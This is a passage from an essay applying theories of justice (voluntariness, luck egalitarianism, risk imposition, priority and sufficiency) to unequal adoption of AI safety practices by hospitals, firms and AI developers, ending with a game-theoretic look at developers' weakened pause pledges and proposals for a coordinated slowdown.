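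B could also have done without the tool. Whether this was acceptable depends on how many deteriorating patients B's nurses would miss on their own. The table combines B's earlier figures with two invented rates for the nurses, and assumes that staff rely entirely on the tool once they have it. As before, 1,000 of B's patients deteriorate each year.

| What B does | Patients missed if nurses alone miss 10% | Patients missed if nurses alone miss 20% |
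|---|---|---|
| Evaluates the tool and uses it | 60 | 60 |
| Uses the tool without evaluating it | 120 | 120 |
| Does not use the tool | 100 | 200 |

If the nurses miss 10%, B would have 20 fewer misses a year without the untested tool and would save its price, so B cannot claim that it had no acceptable alternative. But if the nurses miss 20%, giving up the tool would mean 80 more misses a year, and using it untested is the best B can do without closing the ward. In that case, B's decision is plausibly not voluntary in Olsaretti's sense.

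B may not know which column applies. To find out, it would have to measure how often its nurses and the tool miss patients, which is a large part of an evaluation.

Whether B declined voluntarily also depends on its reasons. Under Olsaretti's test, a choice is involuntary only if the chooser makes it *because* there is no acceptable alternative. If B's managers never asked the price because they had no interest in testing, they declined voluntarily, even though they could not have paid. It is hard to tell from outside whether an organisation declined for lack of interest or lack of money. One clue is whether it accepts when someone else pays and, judging by the health programmes, many would not.

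In Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the libertarian writer Anthony de Jasay objects that acceptability is a matter of degree, while an outcome is either just or unjust. To pay for the test, B might have to close a ward, delay replacing its ambulances or put off repainting the car park. Closing a ward seems unacceptable and putting off the repainting is clearly acceptable, but nobody can say exactly where the line falls. De Jasay is right about this, and it would be a serious problem for a regulator who had to decide which hospitals to excuse. It is less of a problem for judging the argument from choice, because responsibility can also come in degrees. B's managers could be partly responsible for a choice between two bad options.

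### The rich developer and the firm that never heard

An AI developer that has billions of dollars but publishes no whistleblowing policy has declined voluntarily on either account. For more expensive practices, such as months of testing before a release, the claim that competition left it no choice is weak if it would only lose some customers to a rival, because that would not leave anyone at the company badly off by an objective standard. The claim would be stronger if a delay would bankrupt the company and put its staff out of work.

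Even then, the excuse may not cover developers as a group. In *My Choice, Our Choice*, Lippert-Rasmussen describes cases in which each member of a group is worse off through no choice of their own, but the group is worse off through its members' choices. He argues that luck egalitarians need not regard this as bad. If developers drive one another to skip tests, they cannot say as a group that they had no choice, even though each developer may be able to say so individually.

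A small firm may fail to adopt a safety practice without ever deciding against it. For example, a recruitment agency with 12 staff might use AI to sort job applications and never have heard of testing it for bias. On Nozick's account, the agency was free to test, because nobody violated its rights. Olsaretti's criterion does not excuse the agency either. The agency never considered any alternatives, so it can't have skipped testing because they were unacceptable.

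The result would be different if the agency had heard of the test but wrongly believed that it would cost more than the firm earns in a year. The agency might then be declining because it *thinks* it has no acceptable alternative. Ben Colburn, a critic of Olsaretti's original account, pointed out that a chooser's beliefs can matter. Olsaretti accepts this, but asks why only some kinds of belief should count.

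Passing Olsaretti's test does not make the agency responsible, because she treats voluntariness as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* (Bærøe, Albertsen and Cappelen, 2023) treats knowledge and control as separate conditions. An agency that could not have learned about bias testing would fail the knowledge condition.

However, ignorance can be a firm's own fault. Bærøe and colleagues give the example of Sam, who gets drunk at a party, loses control of his car on the way home and kills a pedestrian. Although Sam was too drunk to control the car, he could have avoided getting drunk. Similarly, the agency may be unable to test for a problem it has never heard of, but it could have asked its supplier how the software treats women and men before using it to reject anyone.

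### Differences that public health excuses

Even if an organisation declined voluntarily, the second premise, that inequalities resulting from free choices are not unjust, needs a defence. Researchers have debated a similar claim about health for decades.

In *The concepts and principles of equity and health*, Whitehead does not normally count harm from freely chosen behaviour, such as a dangerous sport, as an inequity. She also excuses the temporary advantage of a group that is first to adopt a healthy behaviour, provided that other groups have the means to catch up fairly soon. But she writes that many would judge differences in health to be avoidable and unjust when they result from a severely restricted choice of lifestyle.

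Hospital A's lead over Hospital B can be excused as an early adopter's short-lived advantage only if B has the means to follow. Independent US hospitals fell further behind hospital systems between 2023 and 2024, so a defender of voluntary AI safety who calls the gap temporary has to explain how hospitals without money or analysts will catch up.

What counts as avoidable also changes. *An empirical study of the 'underscreened' in organised cervical screening* (Williams and Carter, 2016) reports the criticism that Whitehead's categories depend on the available technology and on how people see risky behaviour. A hospital that cannot test its AI at a reasonable price today might be able to next year, and the same gap would then be avoidable.

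Andersen, in *Hvorfor er sociale uligheder i sundhed uretfærdige?* ("Why are social inequalities in health unjust?"), rejects Whitehead's definition altogether. He accepts that responsible choices could in principle justify inequalities in welfare, but argues that individuals are never responsible in the required way for behaviour that raises their risk of disease. Even if he is right about smokers, the conclusion may not extend to a hospital board that skips evaluations, because the board has professional advisers, months to decide and no addiction influencing its choice.

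### Informed refusals of screening

Turning down a cancer test can be a sensible decision. In *Ethical Issues in Population Cancer Screening Programmes*, a review for Ireland's health service, Campbell describes the harms of screening, the most serious of which is overdiagnosis, where doctors find and treat a cancer that would never have troubled the patient. In bowel screening, most of the harm comes from the follow-up examination after a positive result. The Irish consent form gives the risk of a perforated bowel as 1 in 1,000, and about half of patients with a perforation need emergency surgery. Campbell still reports strong evidence that bowel screening does more good than harm. But people weigh small risks differently, and she notes a growing concern that health services should not raise uptake at the expense of voluntary choice.

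This makes the social gradient in screening harder to condemn. According to an editorial quoted on an NHS page, trying to reduce the gradient "might be undesirable or even immoral" if lower uptake among poorer people "was proved to be based on informed autonomous choices". The editorial is almost certainly Essink-Bot and Dekker's comment in *The Lancet* on the ASCEND trials.

Many of those who declined screening probably did not make an informed choice, since many people in the most deprived areas would struggle with the booklet. *Questioning 'Informed Choice' in Medical Screening*, a paper about Denmark, lists some of the assumptions behind informed choice, including that balanced information is available and that the person can understand it. It casts doubt on whether these assumptions hold in practice. The editorial raises the question of how to help people, especially poorer people, make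 informed decisions, and does not recommend leaving the gradient alone.

Better information could widen the gap. *Social patterning of screening uptake and the impact of facilitating informed choices* (Crockett, Wilkinson and Marteau, 2007) reports a survey of 300 people about screening for diabetes. More deprived people tended to focus more on the present, and people who focused on the present were less likely to expect to take part. The disadvantages of screening are mostly immediate, while its benefits come later. Crockett and colleagues therefore suggest that telling everyone more about the harms might put off deprived people the most, so that a government would have to choose between better-informed decisions and more equal health. They call this an "apparent dilemma" and leave open whether it is a real one. Their survey did not measure how fuller information affects uptake.

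A hospital deciding whether to evaluate an AI alarm could face a similar dilemma, because it pays for the evaluation this year and any benefit comes later. A hospital that may not be able to pay its staff in March has to focus on the present. If a regulator honestly told hospitals there is little evidence that evaluation reduces harm, the poorest hospitals might be the first to stop evaluating.

But the reason for respecting an informed refusal is much weaker for a hospital, because its decision mostly affects its patients. It would be strange to say that reducing a gradient in hospitals' testing is immoral just because the managers of the less careful hospitals had thought their decision over.

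### Is an equal opportunity enough?

Someone who accepts all this might still say that justice requires only equal opportunity, as many people who run screening programmes seem to think. Williams and Carter gathered the views of 23 experts on cervical screening, most of whom had worked mainly in Australia or New Zealand. A few thought it enough to offer the same service everywhere and accept that some women would never come. Most wanted to remove practical barriers, such as cost or a lack of female staff. Others wanted separate services for particular cultural groups, especially indigenous women. One thought screening would mean little to women with more urgent problems until someone had dealt with those.

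Despite their differences, most of the experts concentrated on giving women a real chance to be screened. Williams and Carter doubt that this is enough. They report that most studies of removing barriers do not show an increase in uptake. The women may have had a real opportunity and decided against screening, but there is little evidence of that. If the opportunity changes nothing, anyone who makes it the test of a just programme needs to explain why it matters so much, particularly when the programme aims to get women screened.

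Inequality also continues after the test. Poorer women are less likely to receive proper follow-up care after an abnormal result, so equal uptake alone would not give them equal protection from cancer. Similarly, a small hospital might find that its alarm misses too many patients but be unable to persuade the supplier to fix it. An equal opportunity to test is worth much less to that hospital than to a large customer whose complaints the supplier takes seriously.

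We have good reason to value an individual's opportunity for its own sake. A choice about screening can express a woman's own values, and Williams and Carter argue that services designed with a minority group may support its members' self-determination even if uptake does not rise. A hospital's freedom to run an untested alarm has no comparable value. If every hospital had an equal opportunity to evaluate its alarm and none did, their patients would not have benefited from that opportunity.

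### Responsibility and luck

Choice sometimes matters. If it never did, a developer that spent its safety budget on advertising could ask for the same help as a hospital that never had a safety budget, which seems unfair to whoever pays. Luck egalitarians can reasonably hold that some organisations are responsible for what they failed to do.

Bærøe and colleagues defend a limited role for responsibility in healthcare. They ask, among other things, whether a person had a fair opportunity to act differently. They also distinguish being responsible from being *held* responsible, which involves a penalty such as a lower place on a waiting list. Penalising someone can be wrong even if they are responsible. For example, higher charges might lead someone with tuberculosis to avoid testing and infect other people. A state that denied B help because its managers had chosen badly would make a similar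 mistake, since the patients would suffer for it.

Philosophers often add another condition for blame, that the person failed to show proper regard for others. Bærøe and colleagues set this condition aside because unhealthy habits often affect nobody else. That reason does not apply to organisations that use AI on other people. B's managers deserve less blame if they spent months looking for the money than if they made no effort to find it, even though the danger to patients is the same.

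Luck also affects how much harm follows from a free choice. Le Grand (2013), in *Individual Responsibility, Health, and Health Care*, points out that even when people choose a risk such as smoking, luck partly determines whether they become ill. Suppose that 50 equally rich hospitals skip the same test and the tool fails badly at five of them. Since all 50 made the same choice, that choice can't explain why the tool failed at these five rather than the others. Dworkin could reply that this is option luck, and that the unlucky hospitals have no complaint against the lucky ones because they all took the same gamble. That seems right for the managers, but the patients did not choose the gamble.

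### Which refusals the argument excuses

The argument from choice is strongest when an organisation knew about a practice, could have adopted it without giving up anything important, and declined anyway. A rich developer with no whistleblowing policy is a clear example, and it cannot complain that it lags behind its competitors. But the more freely an organisation declined, the easier it is to blame, and the stronger other people's complaints against it may be.

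Hospital B is in the opposite position if it could neither afford the test nor safely do without the tool. Its managers then have a good excuse, but that does not make the inequality just, because they did not choose it in any sense that a luck egalitarian should accept. Only someone who shares Nozick's view of rights could still say that the difference between A and B is just because B was free to adopt. The recruitment agency's case depends on how easily it could have found out about bias testing. If a single question to its supplier would have been enough, ignorance is a poor excuse.

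The argument fully justifies an inequality only when the people who made the choice also bear its consequences. A designer who uses an image generator to sketch ideas for herself, and knowingly chooses not to check it for errors, does no injustice to anyone. Very few hospitals, banks or AI developers bear all the consequences of such a choice themselves.

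## Who is wronged by non-adoption, and what are they owed?

If a hospital doesn't test its AI, the hospital may complain that it has less than its fair share of money and expertise, and its patients may complain that they have less than their fair share of protection. Both complaints often support the same remedy, such as a grant for testing. They support different remedies when the hospital would spend the money on something else, or when another hospital could protect more people with the same money.

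### Can an organisation be a victim of injustice?

Many moral philosophers hold that only individuals matter in the end. On this view, a hospital matters because of what it does for its patients, staff and neighbours. If it closed and they were all just as well off without it, its closure would be no loss.

The main challenge to this view is the idea that some groups are agents in their own right, which Christian List and Philip Pettit defend in *Group Agency* (2011). *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) reports that they argue that groups can believe, desire and act, and that we can't analyse a group's attitudes in terms of its members' attitudes.

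A puzzle about voting helps explain why. Suppose a hospital committee has agreed to pay for a test only if its alarm probably has a fault and the hospital could fix it. The three members disagree.

| | Does the alarm probably have a fault? | Could the hospital fix it? | Should the hospital pay for a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
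| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two reasons and follows the results, it will pay for the test even though two of its three members are against paying. So its decision is more than a report of what most members think.

This makes it reasonable to hold a hospital responsible for its decisions, as well as the managers who voted on them. But an agent can have duties without having interests that matter for their own sake. List and Pettit would give groups legal rights, but more limited ones than individuals have. A hospital needs the rights to own equipment and sign contracts, for example, and we can justify both by their benefits to people.

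Rovane (2014) argues that List and Pettit's position is unstable because they treat groups as real agents while trying to keep a form of individualism on which human beings are the natural persons. If she is right, someone could respond by giving groups a higher moral status. Even so, a hospital cannot feel pain or die young, and an untested alarm is a serious matter because it risks these losses.

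Small firms have a more practical argument that needs no theory of group agents. If an AI supplier gives its large customers the information they need for testing but refuses it to small ones, a small firm could reasonably object, as it might object to a public tender written to suit a rival. This complaint is about how the supplier treats the firm, so a firm that gets the same terms as everyone else and still cannot afford a test has no such complaint. And we want fair terms for firms largely because owners, workers and customers lose out without them.

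### How a hospital's claim derives from its patients' claims

Someone who thinks only individuals matter can still accept that Hospital B has a claim to assistance. B's patients have a claim to protection from a faulty alarm. They cannot test the alarm themselves, but B could if it had the money. Whoever owes the patients this protection may therefore owe B the means to provide it. Child support works similarly, since the money goes to a parent but the claim belongs to the child.

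A derived claim has limits. B could not spend the grant on new offices. If the supplier could fix the alarm for all its customers more cheaply, it would be better to pay the supplier, and B would have no reason to object. The claim's strength depends on the danger to patients, not on how poor the organisation is, so a struggling firm that uses AI only to write its newsletter has almost no claim to help with testing. But B can keep its claim even if its managers made mistakes, because the claim derives from patients who had no part in those mistakes.

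Help is not the obvious remedy when an organisation could protect people by no longer using the software. Job applicants have a claim not to face biased software, which might justify helping a small recruitment agency to test its software. But the agency could also protect them by going back to reading applications itself. B's patients, by contrast, might be in more danger if B switched its alarm off.

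### Risking other people's safety

Declining bowel screening mainly endangers the person who declines, while skipping an AI safety test usually endangers other people. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) offers a way to analyse this difference by separating three roles: deciding on a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. One person can have more than one role, and some combinations are ethically problematic. The next table applies these roles to screening and AI.

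| Decision | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man declines bowel screening | The man | The man, who avoids the trouble and the risks of follow-up | Mainly the man |
| Hospital B does not evaluate its alarm | B's managers | B, which keeps $200,000, and anyone who gains from what it buys instead | Patients who deteriorate |
| A recruitment agency does not test for bias | The agency's owners | The owners | Job applicants |
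| A developer skips tests for cyberattack risks | The company's executives | The company, and customers who get the model sooner | Anyone an attacker might target |

The man makes the decision, benefits from it, and bears the risk. In the developer's case, the people exposed to the risk may have no part in the decision and get nothing from it.

Ordinary risk analysis leaves out these roles. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes its usual rule: accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total harms, with each possible harm multiplied by its probability. He objects with the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country gains more from the factory than it loses, but the people living nearby bear the whole health risk and receive a much smaller share of the benefits.

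Hansson also imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release gas that would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends the repairman and 10 if he releases the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. That is hard to accept when the difference in expected deaths is so large, but fairness to one person could plausibly outweigh a smaller difference.

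B therefore cannot defend its decision just by showing that it saved more than its patients lost. Gabriel makes the related claim that in some major public institutions, an organisation's private goals are not enough to justify using AI, and the organisation must offer a reason the public could accept.

Managers who skip a test are at fault even if they never meant to harm anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) entry compares throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing it down without first checking that nobody is below. The careless thrower has done something less bad, but is still at fault for not looking. The managers may have a better excuse than the careless thrower, because evaluating an alarm takes much more effort than looking over a ledge.

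B might also argue that it has imposed no risk, because its patients were already in danger before it bought the alarm. Whether that is right depends on how many deteriorating patients the nurses would miss without the alarm. If they would miss 20%, an untested alarm that misses 12% makes patients safer, and B has only failed to make them safer still. If they would miss 10%, B has put its patients in greater danger.

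Many people think it worse to endanger someone than to fail to protect them. The difference matters less for a hospital than for a passer-by, because a hospital has accepted a duty to look after its patients. It matters more for an AI developer, because a company whose model helps criminals attack strangers has created a danger those strangers would not otherwise have faced, and so has done more than fail to help them.

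### Whether customers and employees consent

Another defence is that people accept certain risks when they choose a hospital, a bank or an employer, and sometimes they do. For example, a software engineer who volunteers to try her company's untested assistant on her own work has little to complain about if it wastes her afternoon.

But many of the people at risk, including most of B's patients and the victims of cyberattacks, never had a chance to consent. Employees may know that their employer uses AI to schedule work on dangerous machines, but if their only alternative is unemployment, they don't accept the risk voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense.

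Patients can also consent to a tool without consenting to the lack of a test. A well-informed patient at B might prefer an untested alarm to no alarm and still think that B should have tested it. B cannot tell its patients how often the alarm misses people like them without testing it, but it could at least tell them that it hasn't done the test.

But requiring everyone's actual consent would be too strict. Hansson points out that if each person could veto any risk, one resident could stop everyone else from driving in her town, and they could stop her from heating her house with coal. The result would be "a society of stalemates".

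Some theorists therefore ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their position in society. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the arrangement with the best average. Hansson doubts that people who deal with uncertainty in such different ways would ever agree about risk.

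### A right not to be put at risk

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. The right cannot be absolute, because even a careful driver slightly increases other people's chance of dying. An absolute right would rule out almost everything people do, which philosophers call the paralysis problem.

*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two possible solutions and finds serious practical problems with both. One is to set a threshold, so that only risks above a certain size violate anyone's rights. Nozick had already noticed that it would be odd for the tradition he was writing about to ignore small chances of serious harm when it holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

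The other solution is to allow the risk but require compensation. Endörfer thinks compensation is likely to be very important in any fair compromise over risky activities that also do a lot of good, because banning them would mean losing a great deal.

Compensating B's patients would be difficult. B's alarm misses 120 patients a year and would still miss 60 after an evaluation, and B may have no way to tell which of the 120 the evaluation would have helped. Hansson describes the same problem with a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 of them become ill, but nobody can tell which 10 or so would have become ill anyway. A court that demanded proof from each of B's patients might compensate none of them, while a court that compensated all 120 would include about 60 whom the evaluation would not have helped. Money also cannot help a patient who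 has died, so it would usually be better to prevent the harm.

Hansson's own solution is to work out when other considerations can override the right. He rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever someone gets a greater benefit from it, because a company could then endanger one person for another's profit. But if the benefit always had to go to the person at risk, nobody could drive past a pedestrian who gained nothing from the journey. He therefore allows people to exchange risks. For example, I may drive near your house if you may drive near mine, and a factory that makes my shoes may operate near your house if one that makes yours may operate near mine.

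An exchange can benefit everyone and still be unfair, so one more condition is necessary. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule allows a risk only if it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed.

If B's nurses would miss 20% of patients without the alarm, the alarm works to the patients' advantage even though B hasn't tested it. The wider system may still be inequitable, since B's patients run three times the risk that A's do. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't define a fair share. Theories of distributive justice would define it in different ways, and they disagree about which patients to help first.

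### One grant and two hospitals

Suppose A has already evaluated its alarm, B has not, and a foundation offers to pay for work at one of the hospitals. At A, further improvements would halve the misses from 40 to 20 per 1,000. At B, a first evaluation would halve them from 120 to 60. As before, 5,000 patients deteriorate at A each year and 1,000 at B.

| | Misses per 1,000 at A | Misses per 1,000 at B | Gap | Patients missed in a year |
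|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 40 | 120 | 80 | 320 |
| Grant to A | 20 | 120 | 100 | 220 |
| Grant to B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 260 |
| No grant, and A undoes its own evaluation | 80 | 120 | 40 | 520 |

A foundation that wanted only to minimise harm would choose A, because the grant would prevent 100 misses there and 60 at B. But each patient who deteriorates at B would gain more, because the grant would lower their chance of being missed by 6 percentage points, compared with 2 points at A.

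Patients who did not know which hospital they would need might not agree either. If they reasoned as Harsanyi expected, they would choose A for the grant, because the average chance of a miss would then be 3.7% instead of 4.3%. If they reasoned as Rawls expected, they would choose B, because its patients are worst off and only a grant to B would help them.

### Equality and levelling down

Someone who wants to reduce inequality between the hospitals would give the grant to B, which would narrow the gap from 80 to 20. A grant to A would widen it to 100.

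Kuppler and colleagues offer a reason to care about this gap. They argue that people may need or deserve different amounts of a resource, but nobody needs or deserves a higher chance that an algorithm will get their case wrong, so everyone should face the same chance of error. They had public agencies in mind, such as an employment office that uses predictions to allocate training. One office can treat all its clients alike more easily than two hospitals with separate budgets can treat all their patients alike. Still, patients who deteriorate at B have no obvious reason to accept a worse prediction just because B was nearest.

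The last row of the table shows a problem with caring about the gap for its own sake. If A undid its evaluation, the gap would fall from 80 to 40, but A would miss 200 more patients a year and nobody at B would be safer. According to the levelling-down objection, nothing about such a change is good, so equality cannot be valuable in itself.

Smids and Bunnik (2023), in *Can Voluntary Health Insurance for Non-reimbursed Expensive New Treatments Be Just?*, discuss how egalitarians can respond to the levelling-down objection. Telic egalitarians, who think that equality is good in itself, have to accept that levelling down makes things better in one respect. But they can also value health, and so conclude that undoing A's evaluation would be much worse overall. This answers the charge that they want to sabotage A, though it will not persuade a critic who thinks levelling down makes nothing better.

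Giving the grant to B is not levelling down, because B's patients would benefit. But 40 more patients would be missed each year than if A received the grant, and an egalitarian has to argue that a fairer distribution justifies missing those patients.

### Priority and sufficiency

On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The size of the gap doesn't matter in itself, so people who hold this view see nothing good in undoing A's evaluation. They would still help B first if B's patients were sufficiently worse off. If preventing one miss at A has a moral weight of 1 and preventing one at B has a weight of *w*, the grant does more good at B when 60 × *w* is greater than 100, so *w* must be greater than about 1.67.

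The value of *w* depends on what makes a patient badly off. If we judge by risk, B's patients are worse off. Weighting each miss in proportion to the patient's original risk would make *w* equal to 3, and B would get the grant. But if we judge by outcome, a patient who dies after a missed alarm is equally badly off at either hospital. That would make *w* equal to 1, and A would get the grant.

B's patients may also be worse off for other reasons, such as poverty or a lifetime of poor health. Bielick and colleagues argue that the hospitals least able to evaluate AI serve the patients who most need protection, which suggests that this is often the case. A foundation would need to know who the patients are, as well as how often the alarm fails.

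Priority does not guarantee a small hospital anything. As Kuppler and colleagues note, small benefits to enough well-off people can outweigh a large benefit to one badly-off person. If 50,000 patients deteriorated at A each year instead of 5,000, the grant would prevent 1,000 misses there, and *w* would have to exceed 16.7 for B to get the grant.

On the sufficiency view, B's patients are owed enough protection, regardless of how much A's patients have. The decision about the grant then depends on how much protection is enough.

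- If the limit is 70 misses per 1,000, A already meets it, and the grant would bring B down to 60. B should get the grant.
- If the limit is 50, A already meets it and B cannot reach it. A foundation that only wanted more people to have enough would see no point in either grant, but one that wanted to reduce shortfalls would choose B.
- If the limit is 30, the grant would bring all of A's patients within it and none of B's. A foundation that wanted as many people as possible to have enough would choose A.

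Any exact limit is somewhat arbitrary, as Kuppler and colleagues acknowledge, but some are easier to defend than others. A hospital could plausibly owe its patients an alarm that does no worse than its nurses would alone. If the nurses would miss 100 per 1,000, B's untested alarm fails this standard and the evaluated alarm meets it. The standard is probably too low, because patients could reasonably want a new tool to improve on the old arrangements.

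Sufficiency explains some complaints against AI developers better than equality does. Suppose a company releases an untested model that helps criminals attack anyone in the world. If everyone faced the same danger, nobody could object that the risk was unequal, but people could still complain that they had too little protection, or that the company had violated their right, on Hansson's account, not to be exposed to risk.

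### Insurance for expensive treatments

Relational egalitarians hold that justice requires people to stand as equals, so a distribution matters because of how it affects their relations. Smids and Bunnik show how an inequality can be open to a relational objection even if the telic egalitarian's objection to it fails. They consider effective treatments that cost a public health system too much for their benefit. At its list price, for example, the breast cancer drug Trodelvy would have cost the Dutch system €69,000 per patient for about 5.4 extra months of survival, and the government decided not to fund it. If private insurers covered such treatments, people who could afford the premiums would get them, while others with the same disease would not.

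Smids and Bunnik initially assume that incomes are broadly just and that everyone already has good public healthcare. Under those conditions, they reject the objection that the insurance is wrong because it increases inequality. The health gains could outweigh any increase, and inequality may not increase at all, because someone cured of a serious disease moves further from patients who are still ill but closer to the healthy majority.

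The same is true of A's original evaluation. It doubled the gap between the hospitals but reduced the share of all deteriorating patients who were missed from 8.7% to 5.3%. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1. If each patient noticed in time scores 1 and each missed patient scores 0, A's evaluation reduced the coefficient from 0.087 to 0.053. The new grant would reduce it to 0.037 if it went to A and to 0.043 if it went to B. An egalitarian who compares what happens to individuals should therefore give the grant to A, while one who compares hospitals' miss rates should give it to B.

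The relational objection concerns the insurance's effect on people's self-respect and on fraternity, the sense that citizens look after one another. Smids and Bunnik think the number of people left out matters. If only 20% could afford the insurance, most people would be in the same position, but if 80% could, the other 20% might feel abandoned.

Their most striking example is Zolgensma, a gene therapy for children with a rare muscle-wasting disease, with a list price of €1.94 million. For over a year, the Dutch government and the manufacturer had not agreed on a price, and some parents tried to crowdfund the money. If other children had been treated because their parents had insurance, parents without it might have blamed themselves.

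Smids and Bunnik think that such feelings would be partly mistaken, because parents are not at fault for earning too little, and society does care for them by paying for most healthcare. But they still think the damage to people's relations is real. They conclude that governments should be cautious about this insurance, though it could turn out to be the least bad option.

### Whether B's patients stand as equals

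B's patients resemble the 20% in the insurance example, because five in six deteriorating patients are at A. But most of them don't know about A's evaluation, so it probably doesn't affect their self-respect. A relational egalitarian can still object to their position. A tenant whose landlord can evict her on a whim is in an unequal relationship even if she has never thought about it. B's patients similarly depend on managers who don't have to tell them that the alarm is untested, and on a supplier that might not listen to them.

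The inequality between the hospitals is also harder to defend than the inequality the insurance creates. Smids and Bunnik argue that society has already met its obligations to the uninsured by giving them comprehensive care, and that the insurance only adds expensive extras. Noticing when a patient is about to deteriorate looks more like basic care than an extra.

Smids and Bunnik's defence of insurance also depends on incomes being just. If incomes are unjust, they say, governments should allow the insurance only if everyone who wants it can afford it. Suppose that B is poor because its county has never had its fair share of public money. It would be better to give B the means to test its alarm than to forbid A to test, which would make A's patients less safe without helping B's. The case would be different if A's testing harmed B, for instance because A had hired the only analyst in the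 region. Smids and Bunnik have a similar worry about insured patients taking up beds and staff in public hospitals.

A grant might not be enough to make B's patients equals. Blacksher (2026), in *Health Inequalities, Intersectionality, and Justice*, adapts the theory of the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that everyone should have a real opportunity to act as a peer in public life. Fraser argues that societies deny people this opportunity through economic deprivation and a lack of respect or political voice. Blacksher warns that disrespect can be missing from theories about fair shares, as poverty can be from theories about respect.

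This suggests that B's patients are owed more than a better alarm. They should be able to find out whether the hospital has tested its AI, complain if it has not, and have some influence over which tools it uses. B could probably provide this for much less than $200,000. But a seat on the hospital's AI committee does not make a patient safer if the alarm still misses 12% of cases.

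## Who should bear the cost when competitors do not adopt?

Like Hospital A, an AI developer that pays for safety testing can complain that a rival saves the money and releases sooner. The rival also gains if the testing prevents an accident, because an accident at one company can make customers distrust the others too. Economists call such a rival a free rider because it benefits from the testing without helping to pay for it.

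To judge the complaint, we need to know how much the careful developer really loses and whether its rivals owe it anything.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to adopt an expensive safety practice. The table scores each outcome by its value to each developer, with the first developer's score first.

| | Second adopts | Second declines |
|---|---|---|
| First adopts | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
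| First declines | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second developer adopts, the first gets 4 by adopting and 5 by declining. If the second declines, the first gets 1 by adopting and 2 by declining. The first developer therefore does better by declining in either case, and the same is true for the second. Both decline and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will adopt still gains by declining.

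If the score for declining alone drops from 5 to 3, perhaps because some customers avoid a company that skips its tests, each developer does better by adopting when the other adopts (4 instead of 3). Once both have adopted, neither has a reason to stop. But each still does better by declining when the other declines (2 instead of 1), so both could remain stuck at 2.

The outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If a developer thinks its rival will adopt with probability *p*, adopting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and declining is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so adopting is better when *p* is more than a half. Proof that a rival is testing could therefore be enough to make both adopt in this version, though it would change nothing in the original version.

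Developers release models repeatedly, though, which can encourage adoption even with the original scores. Suppose each adopts until it catches the other declining, and then declines for good. A developer that cheats gains 1 immediately, by getting 5 instead of 4, and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating brings no overall gain if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. If cheating can go unnoticed for two rounds, that chance has to be at least 58%. Inspection therefore helps by catching cheating sooner, but a developer that expects its next model to win the race outright has little reason to fear later punishment.

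The scores leave out the public, who would suffer most from a serious accident, and customers, who could lose from a deal that suits both developers, such as an agreement to release new models slowly and keep prices high. The real industry also has more than two developers, so a single careless developer might take business from a few careful ones.

### Weaker promises to pause

Developers have behaved roughly as the game predicts. The top four companies in the Index have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached specified levels of danger. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk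 and that several reviewers share its concerns.

Anthropic's change is the most striking because the promise was central to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have before building more dangerous models. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Its main reason was that if a careful developer paused, the world might become less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would fall too far behind to do useful safety research.

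If Anthropic's reasoning is right, a lone pause would harm the public as well as the company, and nobody should demand one. But any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most developers probably see themselves that way. If each will pause only when the others do, a pause requires one of them to go first or all of them to agree to pause together.

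### The calls to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed such an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, and that a coordinated slowdown would let them do so "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He set out three steps:

- Each leading developer would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
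- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek a similar agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second step is harder, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less.

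Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment to embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also supported pacing, but thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, took a different view. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes him as saying that a company shouldn't release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe. This is good advice, but it doesn't help a company whose rivals are too easily convinced that their own products are safe.

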